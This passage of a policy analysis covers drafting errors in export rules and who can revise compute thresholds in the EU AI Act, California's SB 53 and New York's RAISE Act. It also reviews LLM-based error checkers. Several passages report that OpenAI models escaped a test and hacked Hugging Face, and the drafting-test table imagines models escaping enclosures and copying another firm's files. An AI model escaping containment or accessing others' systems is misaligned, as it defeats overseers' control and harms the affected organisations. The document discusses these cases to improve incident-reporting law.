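The order is also a bad financial risk. Miller & Chevalier report that the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million after its compliance staff applied a legal test that does not appear in the export rules. That was twice the value of the transactions, the most the statute allows. For this order, the maximum would be $80 million. If the distributor expects a profit of $4 million, a 5% chance of the maximum penalty cancels it out. A wilful violation is also a crime. The government would have five years to act, until August 2030, which is well into the next administration.

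The distributor should apply for a licence, or ask BIS in writing whether it needs one, and hold the shipment until it has an answer. It may lose the order as a result. If it has already shipped the machines, it should stop servicing them, because of General Prohibition 10, and consider reporting itself. The German company Bosch reported itself over sales to Huawei. It still paid about $36 million in June 2026, but the Justice Department cited the disclosure when it declined to pursue criminal charges.

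In April 2024, the drafting error would have hurt a dealer in Hanoi that wanted to sell an RTX 4090 graphics card to a Chinese-owned company in the same city. The preamble to BIS's corrections rule allowed the sale, but the binding text did not.

The dealer should still follow the text, because judges use a preamble to resolve an ambiguity in a rule, and this rule was not ambiguous. If the dealer sold the card and BIS objected, it would have a reasonable fair-notice defence, since BIS itself had described the sale as permitted. But it could use that defence only after BIS had brought a case, and the legal fees would far exceed the price of the card. The dealer could instead apply for a licence, quoting the preamble, and could point out the mismatch to BIS before comments closed. Meanwhile, the customer could lawfully get the card from an American exporter, so the dealer would lose the sale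 because of BIS's mistake, with no compensation under the export rules.

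## Who should be able to change the thresholds and definitions in frontier AI rules?

Courts will not replace a badly chosen number in an AI law, so another body has to update the threshold. The EU AI Act gives the Commission that power. In California and New York, the legislature has to pass another act.

### The Commission can change the EU number

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as testing the models for dangerous capabilities. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the figure whose exponent was wrong in some translations. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

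Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council have three months to object after the Commission adopts a delegated act, and either can extend that by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's delegated power at any time. The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes that. Neither has to vote in favour of a new threshold, so setting one by delegated act is much faster than passing an amending law.

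The Act also provides for models that the threshold misclassifies. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

### California's technology department can only recommend

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer of a frontier model must publish a report when releasing it. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

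By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but it cannot change them itself. The department reproduces the relevant section in *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* and invited public input until June 2026. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators agreed to make it urgent.

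California considered stronger arrangements twice. In 2024 the Legislature passed SB 1047, under which a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model each year by regulation, with a board's approval, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then examined an early version of SB 53 that would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. The committee later recorded that the yearly recommendations had replaced this power after opposition.

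The statute states the purpose of each definition, which makes it easier to spot where a definition doesn't match its purpose. "Large frontier developer", for example, is supposed to cover "well-resourced" developers, but the test is revenue. A start-up that has raised $5 billion from investors and sells nothing is well resourced but falls outside the definition. The department could recommend adding a test based on capital or spending.

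The department has no such mandate for the Act's other definitions, including its definition of a reportable incident. As enacted, the Act counts loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the Act, called that a mistake.

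In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California released recommendations that would give state authorities more discretion. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists baseline safety standards for all AI companies, a power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature would first have to grant those powers.

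### New York signed first and amended later

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she described the planned changes and then wrote, "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill." Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

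Under the original Act's main test, a frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations to train and had a computing cost above $100 million. The final version follows California's definition of the models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the amendments also replaced the cost test for developers with California's $500 million revenue test, lowered the penalties and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They postponed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

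Dropping the cost test for models removed a threshold whose effect would have changed without any amendment. H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed need about 70 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. That costs $140 million at $2 an hour but only $98 million at $1.40, so a model just over the computing limit could have fallen outside the law because chip rental got cheaper.

For 98 days, the statute book contained a version of the law that Governor Hochul and legislators had already agreed to replace. National Law Review's January analysis described the law as it would read after the changes. This was risky, since Senators Lincoln and Dodd had also agreed on a correction before their bill became law, and they waited more than four years for it. Hochul had more leverage because the legislature needed her signature, and she settled the changes with legislators before signing.

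*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that New York's new office can make rules. A general power to make rules under a statute does not ordinarily include the power to change the statute's definitions, so changing the 10^26 figure would ordinarily take another act. A change in California's law would not carry over to New York. Illinois also has its own frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so keeping the states aligned may require several legislatures to act.

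### Federal law has not displaced the state laws

No federal statute had overridden the California or New York law by early December 2026. A bipartisan House draft would have displaced state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Six months later, Smith still treated a federal standard as a possibility and expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

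The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). This is right about presidents acting alone but a little too broad for agencies, because a valid federal regulation can override state law where Congress has given the agency the necessary power.

A federal definition could still enter California law through the technology department's recommendations, which must align with any definition in federal law or regulation as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. If the federal definition had a gap, the department would need to notice it before recommending the same wording.

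| Law | Computing threshold | What the count includes | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | All computation used for training; recital 111 includes generating synthetic data | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Legislature, after yearly recommendations |
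| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Follows California's definition | Legislature |

### What does a limit of 10^26 cover?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53's definition is supposed to apply to models "at the frontier", so the 10^26 threshold was excluding models the definition was meant to cover.

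Counting the later stages of training does not help, because the figure already included reinforcement learning, according to a clarification reported on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement was about most Claude models, so the strongest ones may well have used more.

That possibility matters because some duties under SB 53 depend on the developer and others on the model. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains model A with 3×10^26 operations. It then trains a more capable model B with 7×10^25 operations, plus 2×10^25 for reinforcement learning. Model A makes the company a large frontier developer, so it must publish a safety framework. But B's total is only 9×10^25, so the company does not have to publish the report required for a new frontier model. A rival that has trained only models like B is outside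 the Act. B is well above the EU's lower threshold.

The counting rules can also give different totals for the same model. Suppose the company used another 2×10^25 operations to have A write training text for B. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts synthetic data generation, so B's EU total is 1.1×10^26. California's text mentions the training run and later modifications but not data generation, so on the natural reading B's total there stays at 9×10^25.

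Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, raises the same problem. New York's original Act separately covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. California's definition has no such clause.

Another gap appears when two companies build one model. If one company releases a model trained with 9×10^25 operations and a second company adds 2×10^25, the combined total makes it a frontier model under SB 53. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the limit, and neither company has. Under a literal reading, the model therefore has no frontier developer. Legislators may have wanted to protect small firms that adapt open models, or they may not have considered this combination.

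The Commission addressed a similar question in its guidelines of July 2025. As a guide, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. In the example, the threshold would be 3×10^25 operations.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the training compute for Claude models had usually been too high. Outsiders relying on them could have concluded that SB 53 covered models it did not. The statute directs the technology department to prefer simple definitions that others can verify and that developers can apply before training starts. A compute threshold is good for planning, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that outsiders have difficulty verifying whether a model exceeds it.

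Legislators chose the 10^26 threshold and expected to revisit it, so it is not a drafting error. In findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they warned that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. They did not anticipate that one of the largest developers would advance the frontier with a model below the threshold.

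### How quickly does the number go out of date?

Developers can make a model more capable by using more computing power or better algorithms, as Barnett (2025) explains. A computing threshold measures only the computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8×10^24, operations two years later. The table also shows a slower and a faster rate.

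| Yearly efficiency gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 |
| Sixfold | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 |
| Tenfold | 1.0×10^25 | 1.0×10^24 |

The calculation assumes that the gain stays constant, that it applies equally to models of every size, and that the developer knows the new methods. "Match" here means reaching the same general level on benchmarks. Two models with equal scores can differ in a dangerous skill such as designing a pathogen, so the figures are only a rough guide to risk.

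The practical difference is still large. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need eight years to perform 10^26 operations, but only 81 days to perform 2.8×10^24. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost falls from $140 million to about $4 million. At the sixfold rate, such a model would fall below the EU's threshold after 15 months.

Whether the threshold should fall this fast depends on the law's purpose. If legislators want to regulate only the few most advanced models, a copy of a two-year-old model no longer belongs in that group, and the threshold might even have to rise as leading developers use more computing power. If they want to regulate every model that could help somebody kill 50 people, the threshold has to fall as that capability requires less computing power. SB 53 contains both ideas. It aims at models "at the frontier", but it defines catastrophic risk by an absolute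 amount of harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Legislators should decide which level of capability the law covers, because that determines whom it applies to. Working out the threshold that matches that capability is more technical and has to be done more often. If California's department recommended the right threshold for a fixed capability on 1 January 2027, and the legislature enacted it a year later, it would already be six times too high. During the three-month objection period for an EU delegated act, a correct threshold would become about 1.6 times too high.

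### Why an agency cannot simply correct a number in a statute

In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the US Supreme Court reviewed an agency's attempt to make a statutory threshold workable. The Clean Air Act required permits for new industrial plants and other large sources that could emit more than 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons for some kinds of source. Those amounts made sense for pollutants such as sulphur dioxide but little sense for carbon dioxide, because even a large building's heating system can emit that much of it.

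When EPA began to regulate greenhouse gases, it concluded that the permit requirement covered them. It estimated that this would increase applications for construction permits from about 800 to nearly 82,000 a year. It therefore initially raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons and planned to consider lower thresholds later.

The Court held that EPA could not do this, because Congress had written clear numbers and an agency may not replace them, even to avoid results that Congress would never have wanted. But the Court did find flexibility in the words "any air pollutant", which it said did not have to include greenhouse gases in this part of the Act. Those gases alone therefore could not make a source need a permit, though EPA could still require greenhouse gas controls from sources that needed permits for other pollutants. By the Court's account, EPA could still regulate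 sources responsible for 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, compared with the 86% it had wanted.

Justice Breyer, writing for the four justices who disagreed about the threshold, argued that if judges could read an unwritten limit into "any air pollutant", they could instead read one into the class of sources and exempt the small ones for which the permits made no sense. He thought this would have followed Congress's purpose more closely. The advantage of the majority's approach is that people can rely on a number in a statute without wondering whether an agency still considers it sensible.

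The case concerned a federal agency, so it does not settle how California or New York courts will read their own laws. But an agency enforcing a federal AI statute with a fixed threshold would face the same limit. If Congress wrote 10^26 into a statute and said nothing about changing it, the agency could not enforce 10^25 instead on the grounds that algorithms had improved. It also could not raise the threshold to spare small developers, since the EPA change that the court rejected had reduced the number of businesses that needed permits.

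The agency could still interpret the words around the number. It might say that "training" includes generating synthetic data, which would bring model B above 10^26. Since *Loper Bright*, however, a federal court would decide for itself whether that was the best reading. Some gaps are also too large for interpretation to close, since no plausible reading of "training" would raise a count of 2.8×10^24 operations to 10^26.

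Congress can avoid the problem by explicitly giving the agency power to change the number, as Parliament and the Council did in Article 51(3).

### Where should the threshold go?

Keeping the threshold in the statute lets elected legislators decide who has to obey the law. It also makes the rule predictable, which matters to a company planning a months-long training run. Opponents of the Attorney General's power over SB 53 got this arrangement. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, likes the Act's narrow scope but argues in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that the law's value depends on whether the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

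The main objection to relying on legislatures to change the rules is that they may not get round to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned from a group of academics after vetoing SB 1047, recommended mechanisms for revising both the values of thresholds and the measures they use. The 2017 tax act supports that advice, since Congress left even undisputed mistakes in it for years. Fixing a number in statute doesn't prevent industry influence either, because companies can lobby legislators not to change it.

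An annex makes a long law easier to read and separates technical details from the main duties. The EU uses annexes this way, and its legislators let the Commission change several of them by delegated act. But putting a number in an annex makes it easier to change only if the law also specifies who may change it. The AI Act's list of product laws is in Annex I, for example, but legislators still needed the Omnibus to take machinery largely out of the Act.

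Automatic indexing would change the threshold by a formula, without a new decision each time. BIS adopted a version of this in the AI Diffusion Rule, which did not control closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. As developers released stronger open models, more closed models would have become exempt. Indexing is predictable and hard to lobby against once the formula is law. But legislators would be writing a forecast into the statute, as they did with the AI Act's dates for high-risk systems. If they assumed a sixfold yearly gain and the true gain was threefold, the threshold would be twice too low after one year and sixteen times too low after four. Small developers with unremarkable models would then have duties meant for leading developers.

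Case-by-case designation is the most direct answer to a model such as B. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model itself or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using criteria that include the model's capabilities and number of users. Newsom's 2024 veto message gives the best argument for looking beyond size. It warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. (The governor signed SB 53 a year later with a computing threshold and no power to designate smaller models.)

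Designation is also the least predictable option. A developer may not know its duties until after it has released the model, and the regulator has to know enough about the model to single it out. BIS's letters to Nvidia show how fast such a power can work, and how far a particular company's duties can differ from the published rule. Publishing each designation with reasons would reduce that gap. Designation works better as a supplement to a numerical threshold than as a replacement, because few regulators could examine every model.

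Letting an agency change a threshold within limits combines speed with some democratic control. California's legislature supported this approach in SB 1047, and the EU adopted it. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure published by the California Attorney General's office, would likewise set a test of 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation".

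Industry capture is a serious objection to this approach. A handful of developers have the best information on training compute, as Kaplan's disclosure showed, and they can afford to take part in every consultation. An agency that depends on them may set a threshold that suits them. But weaker rules are not always in their interest. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack. Large developers can also benefit from a low threshold if the paperwork burdens smaller competitors more.

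A change of administration is also a danger, as the end of the Diffusion Rule showed. An agency with unlimited power over a threshold could raise it until the law covered nobody.

Numerical limits would deal with part of this. A statute could state which models it is meant to cover, set the initial threshold at 10^26 and let the agency change it to any number between 10^24 and 10^27, provided the agency publishes its reasons and legislators have a period in which to object. The EU's power has no such range, so it is limited by the purpose in Article 51(3) and by the ability of Parliament and the Council to object. In the United States, Congress would have to object by passing a law during a waiting period, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that one chamber cannot cancel an agency's decision by its own vote.

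Even with a range, the legislature would soon have to act again. If the agency lowered the threshold to keep up with a sixfold yearly gain, it would reach the floor of 10^24 in a little over two and a half years.

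## Which drafting and release practices make errors easier to find and fix?

A power to change a rule is useful only if somebody notices that the rule is wrong. Outsiders found many of the errors in chip controls and tax law soon after publication by comparing the text with a real product or set of accounts. Drafters can arrange for some of that comparison to happen earlier, ideally before anyone has to obey the rule.

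### Testing the text against cases

Before writing a provision, drafters can list situations that it should and should not cover. Someone who has not seen the intended answers then applies the draft to each situation. If their answers differ from the intended ones, either the text is wrong or the drafters have not decided what they want.

Suppose a legislature wants an AI safety office to hear about serious harm caused by frontier models, and about models that escape their developers' control. The drafters try three versions of a reporting duty:

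- **Draft 1.** A developer must report any event connected with the operation of its model that causes a death, a serious injury or a loss of more than $1 million.
- **Draft 2.** A developer must report any event in which its model's output or actions cause such harm, or in which its model gets past a restriction that the developer placed on it.
- **Draft 3.** A developer must report any event in which its model's output or actions cause such harm, or in which its model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers.

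| Case | Should the developer report it? | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital follows a model's tenfold error in a drug dose, and the patient dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model that runs a company's accounts pays $3 million to a fraudster | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model escapes from a test and copies files from another company's server; nobody is hurt and repairs cost $40,000 | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
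| A technician repairing a server that runs the model dies of an electric shock | No | **Yes** | No | No |
| In a planned test, a model gets out of an inner enclosure into an outer one that the testers built to catch it | No | No | **Yes** | No |
| A model tells a customer that a shop is open when it is closed | No | No | No | No |

Draft 1 does not cover the escape because the harm was too small, much as California's definition did not cover the hack of Hugging Face. It does cover the electrical accident, which is a matter for workplace-safety inspectors. Draft 2 corrects both errors but wrongly requires developers to report routine safety tests. The drafters would have overlooked this new error if they had rechecked only the two cases that failed. For the same reason, programmers rerun all their old tests after every change to their software.

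The list tests the draft only against situations that somebody thought of. For example, if the model had broken into its developer's own payroll system, Draft 3 would not require a report, even though the developer had plainly lost control of the model. The drafters would not notice this gap unless they added a seventh case.

A single well-chosen case can expose a fault that many readers have missed, as with the 85% limit for rural cooperatives. Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, give another example from the US tax relief on selling a home. A husband has long owned and lived in a house, but his wife has lived there for only one year, instead of the usual two, when her job forces them to sell. On one reading of the statute, the couple can exclude $500,000 of profit from tax. On another, they can exclude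 only $375,000, which is all of his $250,000 allowance plus half of hers. The statute's phrase "whichever is applicable" doesn't settle which limit applies. Tax regulations later adopted the lower figure.

Testing a draft rule on sample cases takes hours rather than months. Agreeing on the answers is harder, because legislators sometimes choose vague words to avoid a disagreement. Where they can agree, publishing the cases with the rule gives later readers evidence of intent, which is often missing.

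### Confidential review by engineers

An agency that fears stockpiling can still show its draft to a few specialist engineers in confidence. It could give each of them the text and a set of product data sheets, and ask which products need a licence. The wording is unclear if the engineers disagree with one another, and probably clear but wrong if they agree on an answer that differs from the agency's. Anyone who works with vacuum equipment would also have had a good chance of noticing that BIS had set a pressure a thousand times too high.

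The Administrative Conference of the United States is a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Its *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024) recommends that agencies consider approaching selected people before they decide to skip public comment, and describe those contacts in the published rule.

The main drawback of a small review panel is favouritism. The best-qualified engineers often work for companies that the rule will regulate, and early knowledge of a chip limit is worth a lot of money. Academics and retired engineers have less to gain but know less about products that are about to launch. Members of a small panel also share blind spots. Experts on hedge funds might never have thought of the small banks that the Volcker Rule nearly hurt.

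### What software can check

A simple script can confirm that every cross-reference leads to an existing provision. It would have caught BIS's eleven references to a missing note, but not the wrong range of paragraphs in the Cyber Resilience Act, because all those paragraphs existed. Finding that error required some understanding of the exemption's purpose, which is a reason to try language models.

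In *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted 7,306 errors in 488 Chinese technical standards, about 15 in each, and asked 14 language models to find them. An answer counted only if it gave the right section and the right type of error. The best model working alone found 52% of the errors, while human reviewers found 83%. Results varied widely by type of error.

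| What the reviewer had to check | Share found, from the weakest model to the strongest |
|---|---|
| The body of the standard stays within its stated scope | 33–82% |
| Sections have the right order, titles and numbering | 25–76% |
| The list of referenced standards is complete and correct | 32–60% |
| "Shall", "should" and "may" express the intended strength | 13–42% |
| The text uses terms as the standard defines them | 12–26% |

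The poor result on defined terms is the most worrying for regulators, because what a technical rule covers depends heavily on its definitions.

Wang and colleagues found more errors by dividing up the work. One AI agent read the whole document, others looked for particular kinds of error, and simple scanners checked things like numbering and references. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, this raised the share of errors found from 51% to 73%. Without the agent that read the whole document, the share dropped to about 42%, so checking a rule piece by piece is not enough.

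These percentages leave out false alarms. The benchmark's overall score barely penalises them, since a hundred wrong reports about a document reduce its score by only 7.5%. A calculation from the published scores suggests that the best multi-agent system made roughly 145 reports per document that matched no planted error, and the human reviewers made about 55. Some of these reports may concern genuine faults already in the standards, or planted errors that the reviewer put in the wrong category.

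The problem is clearer in tests on contracts. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) inserted flaws into contracts and asked four models whether each contract contained one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for nearly every contract in one collection. It flagged about 92% of the flawed contracts, but about half of the contracts it flagged were ones the researchers had not altered.

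A drafting office that uses software to find contradictions has to decide how many false alarms its staff can review. *LegalWiz* (2025) compared methods of finding contradictions within legal documents. For every 100 real contradictions, a model trained to compare pairs of sentences would find about 82, but staff would have to read 219 alarms. A general language model would find 76, and staff would have to read 103 alarms. The general model seems the better choice unless missing a contradiction would do serious harm.

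Translating a rule into formal logic gives more consistent results than prompting a language model. In the home-sale case, Yadamsuren and colleagues found that a logic program reliably detected the conflict, while GPT-4o, an older model, detected it with only one of three prompting methods. But the researchers already knew about the conflict and had coded both readings, so the program only confirmed a known problem.

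Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so a checker would probably do better today. It can recheck every new version of a draft overnight. But officials may treat a clean result as a reason to skip the human reader, who found far more errors in the Chinese standards than the checker did. An agency with a secret draft also needs a model it can run on its own secure computers.

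### Leaving room for corrections at publication

A rule can take legal effect before it requires compliance. In the meantime, the agency can issue licences and answer questions, and nobody yet has to comply with an error found in the text. The gap has to be long enough for the agency to receive comments and publish corrections. For example, with 60 days for comments, 60 for corrections and 30 for companies to adjust, compliance would begin 150 days after publication. The AI Diffusion Rule had a four-month gap, but comments closed on the day compliance was due to begin.

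An agency that runs out of time can postpone the compliance date. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) gives the example of a 2017 rule in which the US health department postponed nutrition labelling for restaurant menus without prior public comment. Any delay leaves the public without the protection for longer, and in export control it also lets buyers stockpile. One compromise is to apply the well-understood provisions immediately and delay only the new ones.

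Corrections need savings clauses, like the ones BIS has used for shipments already on their way. If a correction extends a duty to more people, a company that relied on the printed text should have time to finish transactions it had already begun. This will let through some goods that regulators wanted to stop, so the clause should not cover orders placed after the correction appears.

Stating the purpose of each definition helps readers tell an error from a choice. In the invented reporting duty, the purpose includes hearing about models that escape their developers' control, so readers can see that leaving out the developer's own payroll system was probably an oversight. Without the stated purpose, the same omission could look like a decision to leave companies' internal affairs alone. But people who agreed on the words of a definition may not agree on its purpose, and stating the purpose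 gives lawyers a second text to argue about.

Drafters can also write provisions so that a court can strike one down, or an agency can replace it, without affecting the rest. For the reporting duty, they would put harm and unauthorised access in separate paragraphs and add a clause stating that each applies without the other. Such a clause does not help if the provisions depend on one another in substance. When BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, for example, it left a gap in the 2023 licence requirement for powerful chips. A sentence reviving the old requirement if the new one lapsed would have prevented the gap.

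### Getting agencies to answer comments

After a rule is issued, comments are the main formal way for outsiders to report errors, but agencies often take no visible action on them. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) examined 123 major rules that agencies had issued without first publishing a proposal. Agencies asked for comments on 77 of these rules, but for 26 of the 77 they neither responded nor issued a follow-up rule. One of the 26 defined a pre-existing medical condition under the Affordable Care Act and had drawn 4,627 comments. GAO found that agencies often improved their rules when they responded to comments, and it recommended that the White House budget office issue guidance encouraging responses. The office saw little benefit in such guidance, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

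Agencies now almost always request comments on major interim final rules, but they still often fail to issue final versions. In its 2026 report, GAO reviewed 116 such rules from January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies requested comments on 115 and received them on 109. They replaced only 52 of the rules with final versions, leaving 64 (55%) without one. In 49 of the 52 final versions, they documented how they had considered the comments.

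The two reports cover different kinds of rule, so they do not prove that follow-up has become worse. Thirty of the 116 rules also concerned a pandemic loan programme that has since closed, so issuing final versions of them may have had little point. But agencies were already leaving interim rules in place without a final version before the pandemic. American Action Forum's *Interim Final Rules* counted 1,392 significant interim final rules since late 1993 and found that agencies had not replaced 61% of them. Older rules were no more likely to have been replaced than newer ones, so lack of time does not explain the figure.

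ACUS recommends giving the public at least 30 days to comment on an interim final rule, and usually at least 60 for a major one. The agency should then publish a final rule that answers all significant comments and confirms, changes or withdraws the interim rule. The weak point is that ACUS sets no deadline for this final rule and asks only that agencies act "as expeditiously as possible". An AI statute could set a deadline, such as 180 days after comments close, but it would also have to specify what happens if the agency misses it.

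For corrections, ACUS favours the direct final rule. The agency publishes the change and takes comments for at least 30 days. The change takes effect only if nobody sends a significant objection; otherwise, the agency withdraws it. The agency can publish an ordinary proposal on the same day as the direct final rule, so that it does not have to start over if someone objects. This method would have suited EPA's "minor technical amendment" on PCBs, because the owners who faced new duties could have objected before the change took effect. It is too slow for an error that is already doing serious harm.

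### Known errors and dated answers

An agency could also keep a public list of reported errors, giving the provision, the date, the agency's view and the planned fix. Companies that later notice the same wrong cross-reference would then not need to pay a lawyer to analyse it. But the list can also reveal loopholes. If BIS had announced its accidental decontrol of powerful computers in November 2023, exporters could have used the error until BIS corrected it. The agency should therefore immediately list errors that make a rule cover too much. Where publicity would invite abuse, it should announce errors that make a rule cover too little only when it fixes them.

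FAQs need similar record-keeping. Each answer should have a number, a date and a history of changes, so that readers don't have to compare saved copies of a web page, as they did with BIS's statement on Huawei chips. Answers should also expire, perhaps after a year, unless the agency has moved the point into the rule itself. Otherwise, more and more of the requirements that apply in practice will be found only on a website. Expiry creates work for the agency and can leave companies without an answer they relied on. Allowing one renewal would ease that problem while avoiding what happened at the CFTC, where a letter meant to last seven weeks remained in effect for more than six years.

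### Reviews and expiry dates

Promises to review a rule often have no effect. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for US programmes that practised "planned adaptation", meaning that they had both committed in advance to reconsider a rule and gathered new evidence for the purpose. Only 5 of the 32 initiatives they examined qualified. Six others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. The highway safety agency did study the effects of its old rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used these studies to change a rule.

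The most developed of the five programmes concerns air pollution. Congress requires EPA to review its air quality limits every five years. EPA staff summarise the latest research, outside scientists check the summary, and officials then decide whether to change the limit. EPA has often been late, and several reviews began only after lawsuits, but the reviews have changed what it measures. EPA first measured all suspended particles, then only those under 10 micrometres, and later set a limit for those under 2.5, as research linked smaller particles more strongly to illness. AI regulators may also need to replace training compute with another measure, and they would miss that need if they reviewed only where the compute threshold is set.

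Lawsuits helped enforce EPA's deadline. Export controls are largely exempt from judicial review, so a deadline there would need a different enforcer, such as a congressional committee that the agency has to answer to in public.

A sunset clause, under which a rule expires unless somebody renews it, puts more pressure on the agency. American Action Forum suggests that interim final rules could expire after three years. That would stop agencies from leaving temporary rules in place indefinitely, but it would also let an administration end a rule it disliked by doing nothing, without giving reasons or answering comments. For safety duties, it is probably better to keep the rule in force and let affected people sue over the missed deadline.

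### The case against easy correction

Companies may delay compliance if they expect a rule to change. Suppose a reporting system costs $2 million and a company sees a 40% chance that a correction will make it useless. Waiting saves $800,000 on average, so the company gains by waiting unless the expected penalty for doing so is higher. Companies that comply early bear the cost of corrections. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties likewise favoured companies that had not yet spent money on compliance.

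Making rules easy to correct also lets lobbyists keep seeking changes. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues) traced the later history of 183 US rules on workplace safety, chemicals, air pollution and broadcasting, and found that the regulated companies prompted many of the revisions. Groups with less money may be able to follow one big rulemaking but not the dozens of small changes that come after it.

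Small firms also have trouble keeping up with rule changes. In one case in the study, the workplace-safety agency OSHA made 189 changes to a single rule, and the published revisions ran to 361 pages. A firm with ten employees usually can't pay someone to read them all, as a large company can.

These are real drawbacks, but making corrections difficult does not avoid them. Wagner and colleagues found that agencies had revised 73% of the rules at least once, and that only a third of the 462 revisions went through formal notice and comment. OSHA once changed "should" to "shall" in a rule on concrete construction and described this as fixing a technical error, though it apparently turned advice into a legal duty. EPA revised a chemical-testing rule five times in six years without formal comment, making changes that each looked minor but were significant together. Without an open correction process,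 agencies would therefore realistically make corrections quietly, which suits well-connected companies even better.

An open process can reduce each of the three drawbacks. The agency can limit lobbying by treating a change as a correction only when it can point to evidence of the original intention, and sending all other changes through normal consultation. It can also have outside scientists check the evidence before officials decide on policy, as EPA does in its air quality reviews. Companies will still lobby, but they will have to dispute a published assessment.

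Fixed correction dates, perhaps twice a year, would reduce delay and the burden on small firms. A company would know when the text could change and that it had to obey the current version until then. Corrections that relax a duty could take effect immediately, because a small firm that misses one only does more than it must. If a correction tightens a duty, it would normally wait for the next date and appear in a complete text with the changes marked.

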